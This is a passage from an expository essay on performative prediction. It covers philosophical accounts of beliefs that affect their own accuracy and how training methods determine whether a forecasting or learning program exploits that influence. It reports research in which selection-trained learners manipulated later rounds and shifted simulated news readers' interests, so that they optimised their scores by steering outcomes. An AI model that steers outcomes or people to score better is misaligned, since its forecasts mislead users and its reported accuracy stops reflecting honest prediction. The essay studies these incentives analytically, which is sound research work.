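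Suppose Emily has accepted the bribe. She can see the child, and she knows that the other ten are certain to come out. Given what she knows, the most accurate credences are 1 for all eleven, and her own are less accurate. Konek and Levinstein call a person epistemically irrational if she prefers another state of belief to her own or ought to, given her evidence. Emily is therefore irrational if she denies the child, but not if she is honest, because then there is no other state she should prefer.

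They offer two reasons for keeping causal effects out of the assessment of beliefs. First, many acts improve accuracy. Building the Large Hadron Collider did, and reading your sister's diary might, but respecting her privacy isn't a defect in your beliefs. Second, the same belief can have different effects depending on how a person comes to hold it. Suppose Emily can reach a credence of 0 through either of two mental processes, and the hidden children respond to only one of them. A causal assessment would favour that process, although both lead to the same belief about the same grass.

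### Is this the stop-gradient's evaluation?

If a person with credences p knows the effects of having them, she estimates the accuracy of an alternative p′ as S(p′, f(p)). Konek and Levinstein require that no p′ score higher than p itself. This is the definition of performative stability, so under a strictly proper scoring rule the beliefs they permit are exactly the fixed points of f.

Konek and Levinstein's verdicts agree with this. They allow only honesty in Imps, only a credence of 1/2 in the original Promotion case, and any credence in Leap. They also consider a harsher boss, who is certain to promote Alice if her credence in her promotion is below 1/2 and certain not to otherwise. No credence is then self-consistent, as with the epidemic warning, and they accept that Alice will be irrational whatever she believes. They compare her to Betsy, who must choose between two buttons that pay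 money into her account. Sensors read Betsy's preferences and arrange the payments so that the button she prefers always pays less. Konek and Levinstein blame such situations on the world, and see no reason why a theory of rationality should guarantee a way out.

The match with stability depends on the scoring rule. In *When Propriety Is Improper*, Blackwell and Drucker (2017) argue that epistemic decision theory gives no good reason to insist on proper rules. The argument they criticise assumes that any coherent set of credences could be rational. But someone who is certain that an event has chance 1, and gives the event itself credence 0, is coherent and could hardly be rational. Without strict propriety, however, an assessment by fit can permit too many credences. If the penalty were the distance from the truth, an honest Emily could have any credence about each hidden child, because every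 credence would have an expected penalty of 1/2. The people who train a forecaster can avoid this problem by choosing a strictly proper rule, whatever the right measure of a person's own concern for truth.

Assessing fit is better for ruling out beliefs than for choosing one. Starting from denial, Emily should prefer certainty about all eleven children. If she adopted it, the hidden children's chances would fall to 1/2 and her expected inaccuracy would be 5, twice what it is under honesty. Only then would she prefer 1/2 for each of them. In the original Promotion case, Alice would never reach 1/2 by following her preferences. Konek and Levinstein say that their account identifies belief states to avoid, and only in a loose sense prescribes what to do.

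Stop-gradient training uses the same comparison but adds a starting point and a step size, which nothing in the assessment of fit supplies.

### Can such beliefs aim at accuracy?

A believer who refuses the bribe gives up accuracy she could have had. Marxen, in *Epistemic Utility Theory's Difficult Future*, objects that this is hard to reconcile with the idea that epistemic norms are good means of acquiring accuracy. Marxen compares the believer to a car trader choosing between a new car and a used one with the same market value. The new car will be worth less than the used one once the trader acquires it. A car is valuable because of its market value, however that value came about, but a sensible trader still considers how acquiring it will change its price.

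Konek and Levinstein use a different analogy. Someone who wants a birthday present to match her partner's desires could buy socks and give her partner a pill that causes a desire for socks. This would probably produce a closer match than trying to find out what her partner already wants. But it would be a bad way to choose a present, because the present is supposed to fit the desire.

The trader wants money and has no reason to care how he gets it, while the giver cares about the direction of the match. Neither analogy can show whether a believer is more like the trader or the giver. But a forecast usually affects someone besides the forecaster. If a gardener asks Emily whether it is safe to mow the lawn and she wrongly reports that the grass is empty, the gardener gains nothing from her ten accurate forecasts about the summerhouse.

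Some philosophers accept giving up one true belief to make ten others accurate. According to Marxen, Richard Pettigrew says we are reluctant to do this because we follow a rule of thumb, which is to check whether a belief fits the evidence. The rule is easier to apply than calculating expected accuracy and almost always gives the same answer, but it fails in bizarre cases like Imps.

Marxen thinks that beliefs influence their own accuracy in many ordinary situations. For example, Sony has to take a course on mathematical proofs and will do well if he completes some unpleasant preparation. When he is highly confident that something will go badly, he can't face preparing for it. Judging by his record, he has an even chance of avoiding this pessimism, so Marxen judges that his credence in doing badly should be 0.5. On a theory that counts the influence of belief, it is better for him to be certain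 that he will do badly, because the expected inaccuracy is then near 0 instead of 0.25.

The intended answer is not clearly self-consistent either. If Sony keeps a credence of 0.5, he is not highly pessimistic, so his record suggests that he will do the work and pass comfortably. That credence is accurate only if he may still become highly pessimistic before the course begins, and in that case it doesn't settle whether he will prepare.

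Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, agrees that beliefs should not get credit for their influence, but argues that we then have to stop saying that they aim at accuracy. In Carr's example, a yoga teacher tells a student that her chance of managing a handstand will equal her confidence that she will manage it. As in Leap, the student knows that certainty of success would be perfectly accurate, with a quadratic score of 0. Yet if she calculates expected scores using her present credence of 0.5, certainty gets −0.5, while 0.5 gets −0.25. When a quantity's actual value is known, its expected value ought to be the same, so Carr concludes that −0.5 can't be the expected accuracy of a belief that the student might adopt. The formula treats a set of credences as a mathematical object and compares it with worlds in which nobody has those credences.

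The same is true of S(p′, f(p)) whenever p′ differs from p. With the chances held at their values under denial, certainty about all eleven children gets a perfect score, although anyone who adopted that certainty would have an expected loss of 5. This does no harm in training, which uses the comparison only to choose a direction, and at a fixed point p′ and p coincide, so the forecaster really receives the score. But the comparison leaves the gap that Carr describes if it is used to justify calling a belief rational. It can't be justified on the grounds that it brings the believer closer to the truth, because in Emily's case it takes her further away.

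Carr also doubts that separating acts from states is enough. James Joyce had defended the separation by comparing such cases with a pill that makes people take one box in Newcomb's problem. A causal theorist might recommend taking the pill and still criticise the one-boxing that follows. Carr replies that the resulting state in the handstand case has no fault, since certainty of success is both coherent and accurate. The only fault is in how the student changed her mind. If she previously thought that learning the teacher's rule should leave her credence at 0.5, she ought to keep it there. Konek and Levinstein's test permits every credence, so it can't require this.

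Another of Carr's examples challenges the idea that you should match your credence to the chance. Suppose that any credence you adopt makes the chance of success 0.5 higher or lower than that credence, except that a credence of 0.79 makes the chance 0.79. The only self-consistent credence is 0.79, but the evidence doesn't seem to support success to that degree. This is a good objection to treating fixed points as measures of evidence. As a forecast, 0.79 would still be accurate, but a learner would have to land on it exactly. At 0.78 or 0.80, the chance would be 0.28 or 0.30, so the correction would move the learner down. Near 1/2 the correction reverses direction, so the learner would probably hover there.

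### Ratifiable beliefs

Joyce later applied ratifiability to beliefs. He proposed that a state of belief is rational only if, supposing one will adopt it, no other option has higher expected accuracy. He uses this condition to rule out Emily's denial. Having a credence partly means being disposed to act on it, but even after adopting a credence of 0, Emily would prefer to make decisions as if she were certain the child was there. She would not ride a bicycle across that patch of grass, for example, so Joyce regards her denial as a sham credence.

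Whether denial is ratifiable depends on what Emily holds fixed. If she supposes that the hidden children would respond to whichever credences she adopted instead, honesty would still carry a penalty of 2.5 and denial a penalty of 1. Denial would then be ratifiable, in agreement with the three theories that recommend it. Denial is not ratifiable if she supposes that the children have already read her mind and are on their way out, because she would then prefer to be certain about all eleven children. The stop-gradient makes the same comparison. The order of events makes that comparison natural here, since once a belief has had its effect, Emily only has to decide what to believe about the result.

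### What an assessment has to know

In *A Problem for Credal Consequentialism*, Caie is less troubled by the bribe than by a difficulty that arises without one. Credal consequentialism, as Caie calls it, is the view that people should adopt the credences they expect to do the most epistemic good. Caie compares it with consequentialism in ethics. If the view gave sensible answers in most ordinary cases, its advice to Emily might be a surprising discovery, and it would be hard to say whether that advice refuted the view.

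Caie argues that the theory doesn't give sensible answers in ordinary cases. Consider someone whose only opinions are about whether it will rain. To compare the possible credences by what they would bring about, she needs an opinion about how accurate each would be if she adopted it, which depends on whether it would then rain. Caie holds that she cannot rule out in advance worlds where her credence affects the weather, strange as they would be, and she has no opinions about them. The expected accuracy is therefore undefined for infinitely many of her options. Caie argues that, under the theory, her credences must then be all permissible, all impermissible, or all impossible to assess. Having more opinions doesn't usually help, because the ways accuracy might depend on her credences multiply faster than the possibilities she can distinguish. She can avoid this problem only by ruling out infinitely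 many of those ways.

Judging a belief by its fit needs much less information. If the person's credence in rain is 0.3 and she knows of no way it influences the rain, she can use that one number to compare every alternative, and 0.3 comes out best. If she knows of an influence, she needs only the probability of rain given her actual credence. Similarly, a program trained on outcomes can correct its forecast of 0.6 using what happened after it made that forecast. To find the score-maximising forecast, it would also need to know what happens after forecasts it has not made.

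## Learners trained on outcomes they influence

A program can find out what happens after other forecasts by making them. Some training procedures have it try other forecasts and others never do, which largely determines where training ends. The theatre critic's curve shows the difference, because its self-consistent forecast is 0.3 and its score-maximising forecast is 0.2. Suppose a program now publishes the forecasts in her place, and the newspaper trains it on what happened to each play.

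### Ordinary gradient training

If the program forecasts 0.2, the play's chance of lasting the year is 0.275. The slope of the quadratic score at that forecast is 1.6 if the play lasts and −0.4 if it closes. The average slope is 0.275 × 1.6 − 0.725 × 0.4 = 0.15, so training raises the forecast on average, even though no other forecast has a higher expected score.

This average leaves out the forecast's effect on the outcome. Raising the forecast by one percentage point makes the play a quarter of a point more likely to last, and at a forecast of 0.2 the program scores −0.64 if the play lasts and −0.04 if it closes. Counting the effect would therefore add 0.25 × (−0.64 + 0.04), or −0.15, to the slope, bringing it to zero. Training on outcomes leaves out this effect even without a stop-gradient command, so the average correction is zero only at 0.3.

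Real models have many adjustable numbers, and their training need not converge. In a survey of the field that Perdomo and colleagues founded, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that it does converge if the training steps shrink over time and the model's influence on the data is weak compared with how sharply the loss curves. The average squared distance from the stable model then falls roughly in proportion to 1/k after k outcomes, as it would without any influence, though more slowly by a constant factor. Releasing the updated model after every outcome works well when the influence is weak. When the influence is stronger, training converges faster if developers collect more outcomes between releases.

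### Trying forecasts and keeping what scores well

With a policy gradient method, the program draws each forecast at random from some range, and training makes the forecasts that scored well more likely. Suppose the program publishes 0.25 for half of the plays and 0.35 for the other half. The lower forecast has the better expected score (−0.206 against −0.216), so training shifts the range downwards. The shift stops when the range is centred on 0.2, where forecasts of 0.15 and 0.25 score equally well.

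Another method keeps a running estimate of the score each forecast earns, called the forecast's value. If the program tries every multiple of 0.1 often enough, the estimates approach these figures.

| Forecast | Play's chance of lasting | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.225 | −0.225 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | −0.21 |
| 0.2 | 0.275 | −0.205 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.21 |
| 0.4 | 0.325 | −0.225 |

Oesterheld and colleagues point out that both methods lead to the score-maximising forecast. The methods compare forecasts that the program actually published, so every score includes the forecast's effect on ticket sales.

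That effect can take a long time to show. The average scores for publishing 0.25 and 0.35 differ by 0.01, and the program would have to publish each forecast for about 2,800 plays before that difference was twice its standard error. By the same standard, about 140 plays are enough to show that a forecast of 0.2 is too low. A method that would eventually exploit its influence might therefore show little sign of doing so in a short training run.

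Researchers often want a learner to exploit its influence. In reinforcement learning, a program uses the rewards from its actions to learn a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) studies cases in which the policy itself changes how the environment behaves. Earlier methods aimed only at performatively stable policies, which can fall short of the best policy by a fixed amount. Chen and Huang's method estimates how the reward changes with the policy, including the effect of the environment's response. Under certain conditions, it provably finds the performatively optimal policy in a reasonable number of steps, and it did better than existing methods in their experiments. This is an improvement if the policy is meant to change the environment, but if it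 is meant to forecast plays, the same change moves the forecast from 0.3 to 0.2.

### Hidden incentives

A training procedure can exploit its influence on outcomes even if its developers built it from parts that ignore the future. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) published an early study of this possibility, *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive hidden if the learner does not respond to it, and warn that a seemingly harmless change to the training procedure can reveal it.

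They designed two small tests. In one, a program predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction is zero for both. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. Such a prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round but removes the uncertainty about the first number in the next. A program passes if it keeps predicting zero.

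The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting | Reward for cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current round's reward by 1/2 and lowers the next round's by 1. A learner that always cooperates gets 0 per round, while one that always defects gets −1/2. The training rewards only the current round, so the learner should defect and fails if it mostly cooperates.

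Learners with ordinary gradient-based training almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many learners train in parallel. It regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly varies their step sizes. With large populations, the learners often failed both tests, and more frequent selection made failure more common. Each learner's own corrections still took no account of the next round, but its current score depended partly on what it had done earlier, so selection favoured learners that had made their own situation easier.

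Krueger and colleagues suggest two explanations. Selection may be based on performance over a longer period than the learners' own corrections are. It may also reflect a correlation, since a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too. When they replaced population-based selection with a policy gradient method that counted the total reward over an interval, learners cooperated only if the interval was longer than one round. That supports the first explanation.

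To test the second, they used Q-learning without any selection. Q-learning keeps a running value for each action. The learner counted only the current reward and usually took the action with the higher value, but tried a random action one time in ten. In 10 of 30 runs it cooperated most of the time, but only when it was initialised with an invented memory of a poor reward for defecting and with cooperation as its previous move. Without this initialisation, it always came to defect.

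The rewards show how a learner can keep cooperating. While it mostly cooperates, an occasional trial defection earns 1/2 and raises the value of defecting. Once that value exceeds the value of cooperating, the learner defects repeatedly, but each defection that follows another earns −1/2. The value of defecting then falls, and the learner goes back to cooperating. In the runs that failed, the values of cooperating and defecting both stayed near −0.07.

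Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner makes the next round easier, the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next. Context swapping brought failures close to the level of ordinary training in both tests, although learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time with a population of ten and selection after every round.

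The remedy did not work in their simulation of a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article made them more interested in its topic, and readers visited more often if they liked what the site showed them. A program learned to predict which article each reader would click. Over 20 trials with populations of 20 programs, selection made the programs accurate sooner, but readers' interests also drifted faster and further, and the mix of readers changed faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. The extra drift appeared only in programs more than 60 per cent accurate, and below that level selection caused less drift than ordinary training.

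Krueger and colleagues describe the simulation as extremely crude, and they built the drift into it, so it can't be used to estimate how much real news sites change their readers. It shows that selection can increase such a change without anyone altering the measure of success. In all these experiments the learner influences later rounds, whereas the critic's forecast influences the event it describes. Selection would reward that influence too, as it did in the bank example, so it would favour a program that always publishes 0.2 over one that always publishes 0.3.

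### Environments that respond to the policy

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) prove in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* that their learners can settle only on ratifiable policies. This seems to contradict the table of values for the critic's forecasts, because their learners also keep a value for each action.

Their opening example is a driverless car that chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers don't know which style it has chosen, so they treat it the same either way. Driving carefully might then add little time to its journeys and prevent many accidents. But if the car always drove carefully, other drivers would learn this and cut in front of it, and its journeys would take much longer. Their expectations depend on the car's policy, so a single careful day doesn't change them.

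Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem works the same way. The predictor knows the learner's policy but cannot foresee each random choice. If the policy takes one box with probability x, the opaque box contains 10 with probability x and nothing otherwise. Taking both boxes adds 5. Taking one box is therefore worth 10x on average and taking both is worth 10x + 5, so taking both is always worth more. But the policy's expected reward is 5 + 5x, which is highest if the learner always takes one box.

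The theorem assumes that, in the long run, the learner almost always chooses an action whose estimated value is at or near the highest, and that if its policy settles, its estimates become accurate for that policy. Under these conditions, the policy can settle only if every action it still takes is among the best available given that policy. Otherwise, the estimate for a worse action would eventually be lower than the estimate for the best one, and the learner would move away from the worse action. In Newcomb's problem, the learner can settle only on taking both boxes, which earns 5, while the best policy earns 10.

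The conditions normally require the learner to keep trying every action. If it stops exploring, it could settle on taking one box because it never found out what taking two would earn. Bell and colleagues prove that such a learner must still be indifferent between any actions it continues to take.

Their idea of ratifiability lets an agent choose a randomised policy and then judge each action while holding that policy fixed. As in the game-show example, a mixture can be ratifiable if the predictor foresees only the probabilities. In this version of Death in Damascus, choosing each city with equal probability is both ratifiable and the best policy. Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if the rewards and the environment's behaviour vary continuously with the policy.

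### Learners that never settle

A learner may be unable to reach the ratifiable policy. A common kind, the epsilon-greedy learner, takes the action with the highest value except in occasional random trials, which become rarer over time. It cannot settle on an even mixture, so it never settles in Death in Damascus. A softmax learner makes each action more likely the higher its value is. Its temperature setting determines how strongly it favours the best action, and gradually lowering the temperature makes it more selective.

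Bell and colleagues tested softmax learners on an uneven version of the problem, in which going to Aleppo yields a reward of 5 even if Death is there. The only ratifiable policy is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3. Under that policy, each city has an expected reward of about 6.67, and no other policy does better. They set the temperature after n rounds to n^(−α) and, for each value of α, did at least 20,000 runs of 5,000 rounds. The learner reliably found the ratifiable policy if the temperature fell slowly enough.

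Slow cooling doesn't always make a learner settle on a policy. In an artificial problem with three actions, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each with probability 1/3, but a learner close to that mixture tends to move away from it. Bell and colleagues prove that a class of learners that includes slowly cooling softmax learners almost surely never settles on any policy in this problem. In the bank example, forecasts near 0.6 also moved away from it, but they could settle at an attracting forecast on either side.

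Learners may also fail to settle in a loss-averse version of rock-paper-scissors. The opponent plays each move with the same probability as the learner does, and the learner gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. If the learner always played rock, the opponent would too, and every game would be a draw. But paper would then look better, so always playing rock isn't ratifiable. The only ratifiable policy is to play all three moves equally often, which earns −3 per game on average. Bell and colleagues found in experiments that epsilon-greedy learners cycled between the moves, and that the cycles got longer over time. They conjecture that neither kind of learner settles in this game, but have not proved it.

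A learner's long-run behavior can also differ from any policy it could settle on. Suppose an epsilon-greedy learner in Newcomb's problem starts out taking one box and values each action by the average of all its past rewards. When it occasionally tries taking two boxes, it earns about 15, so it comes to value that action above taking one box, which earns about 10. It switches to two boxes, now earns only 5 each time, and soon switches back. As it experiments less often, these switches also become rarer, and it could end up taking one box almost every time without ever settling on that policy. Bell and colleagues' conditions on long-run frequencies don't rule this out. The same cycle kept some of Krueger and colleagues' learners cooperating.

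### Whether the trials move the outcome

Some reinforcement learners settle on the action that causal decision theory rejects. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) tested standard learners on robot versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. In both, they learned the action with the highest expected utility. The paper suggests that methods from causal decision theory would be needed where this is undesirable.

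Whether a learner comes to take one box in Newcomb's problem depends on how the predictor works. In most versions, as Bell and colleagues note, the predictor forecasts the action itself with some fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot randomise in a way the predictor fails to foresee. The learner then usually finds the million when it tries one box. One box pays more in its records, so an ordinary learner will come to take one box. If the predictor knows only the policy, the choice in a single trial has no effect on what is in the box, and taking both always pays more.

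The same distinction applies to the critic's program. If the program publishes its forecasts, each trial forecast affects ticket sales. If it seals them, the result depends on what the consultant can predict. A consultant who predicts each forecast, including the random trials, varies the advertising with the trials. A consultant who knows only the program's average forecast bases the advertising on that average, so a single unusual forecast has no effect.

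Suppose this second consultant knows that the program usually writes 0.2. The play's chance is then 0.275 whatever number the program writes this time, so a trial forecast of 0.3 has an expected score of −0.2, compared with −0.205 for 0.2. The program therefore starts to write 0.3 more often. Once it usually writes 0.3, the chance is also 0.3, and no other forecast has a higher expected score.

| Training procedure | Published forecast | Sealed, consultant foresees each number | Sealed, consultant knows only the average |
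|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient training on outcomes | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Policy gradients or learned values | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Selection among whole learners | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The procedures compare forecasts in different ways. Gradient training holds the outcome fixed and compares how slightly different forecasts would have scored on it. Policy gradients and learned values compare forecasts on different plays, and they reward influence only if the play's chance varies with the trial forecasts. Selection compares learners with different habits, so it also rewards any advantage from the consultant's knowledge of those habits.

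A program that learns by trial and error makes the same forecasts as a causal reasoner when the forecasts are published, and also when they are sealed if nobody can foresee its trials. If the consultant does foresee them, the program writes 0.2 in its sealed forecast, as an evidential reasoner would. The trials are then a poor guide to what the forecasts cause, because the advertising varies with the trial forecasts but isn't caused by them. Whether such a program behaves like a causal reasoner therefore depends on the predictor as well as the training procedure.

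A developer can also deliberately separate the trials from the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues mention decoupled approval, which independently draws the action a program takes and the action it submits for approval. Applied to the critic, the program would publish one random forecast and receive the score for another. If each is equally likely to be 0.15 or 0.25, the play's average chance is 0.275 whichever forecast the newspaper scores. A scored forecast of 0.25 then has an expected score of −0.2 and one of 0.15 has −0.215, so training raises the program's forecast towards 0.3. The program still learns by a policy gradient method, but training now ends at the self-consistent forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest using decoupled approval where the score has no usable slope.

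Developers who want the best policy in Newcomb's problem have to evaluate whole policies instead. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which learners assign values to policies and learn to choose the one with the highest evidential expected utility. They also suggest training a program to predict the reward of any policy, though they don't know how practical this would be. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites their theorem as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. It implements an agent that considers a set of possible probability distributions and plans for the worst of them, and applies it to simple Newcomb-like problems.

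### Regret and learning from the whole record

Regret also depends on what the comparison holds fixed. The definition that Treutlein and Hudson use holds fixed the chances that the learner's own forecasts produced, even when the rival forecaster would have published something else. A program that always publishes 0.2 has a regret of about 0.0056 per play, since a rival could have reported 0.275 for the same plays. Always publishing 0.3 leaves the program with no regret.

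Other researchers define regret by scoring the rival on the outcomes its own forecasts would have caused. By this measure, the program that publishes 0.2 has no regret, and the one that publishes 0.3 has a regret of 0.005 per play. Both definitions make sense, but a developer who asks for "no regret" without choosing between them has not decided whether to reward a program for influencing outcomes.

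The rival must also have no advance access to the outcomes. If it did, it could always forecast 0 or 1 correctly and get a perfect quadratic score of 0. The learner's regret would then be the negative of its own score, so minimising regret would lead back to 0.2.

Stuart Armstrong's backward-facing oracle learns only from past outcomes. It looks for the forecasts that would have scored best on all of them, then uses those forecasts for the next case. If it has no information that distinguishes the plays, the best forecast under the quadratic score is the share of past plays that lasted. Each new outcome moves this average by the difference between the outcome and the forecast, divided by the number of plays so far, which makes the process ordinary gradient training with steps that shrink over time.

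Suppose six of the first ten plays lasted, so the oracle starts with a forecast of 0.6. On the critic's curve, its forecast falls to about 0.35 on average after 100 plays and 0.31 after 1,000. The early plays affect the forecast for a long time, but their share of the record keeps shrinking. Treutlein and Hudson use this idea to prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, a version of the oracle trained by gradient steps can converge only to a fixed point.

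If the oracle does have information about each case, it can learn patterns that exist only because of its own forecasts. Suppose the bank's newspaper happens to forecast 0.1 on several Mondays and 0.9 on several Thursdays. Runs will be rare on Mondays and common on Thursdays, and an oracle that receives the day of the week as an input may learn to base its forecasts on it. It then keeps publishing different forecasts on the two days, and the outcomes keep matching them.

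### Language models that predict their own behaviour

Language models can now learn to forecast their own answers. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers edited a model's prompt and recorded whether its behaviour changed. They then trained two models on these records to predict how such edits would affect their own behaviour. Both trained models predicted much better than the original model. The improvement carried over to a different kind of test, in which the model has to predict whether its answer depends on a hint in the prompt.

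The training records already contain the result of each edit, so a model's prediction cannot change the result it is trained to match. In this respect the procedure resembles the training on historical data that Treutlein and Hudson describe. A trained system may still reason differently in use from how it was trained.

Researchers could use the same set-up to test influence by showing the model its prediction before it answers. If the model tends to act as predicted, several predictions may be accurate, as with the bank. Ordinary gradient training on the recorded answers would reward a prediction only for matching the answer that followed. Rewarding whichever predictions turned out best would also encourage the model to make predictions it can easily fulfil, such as complete certainty that an edit will change nothing.
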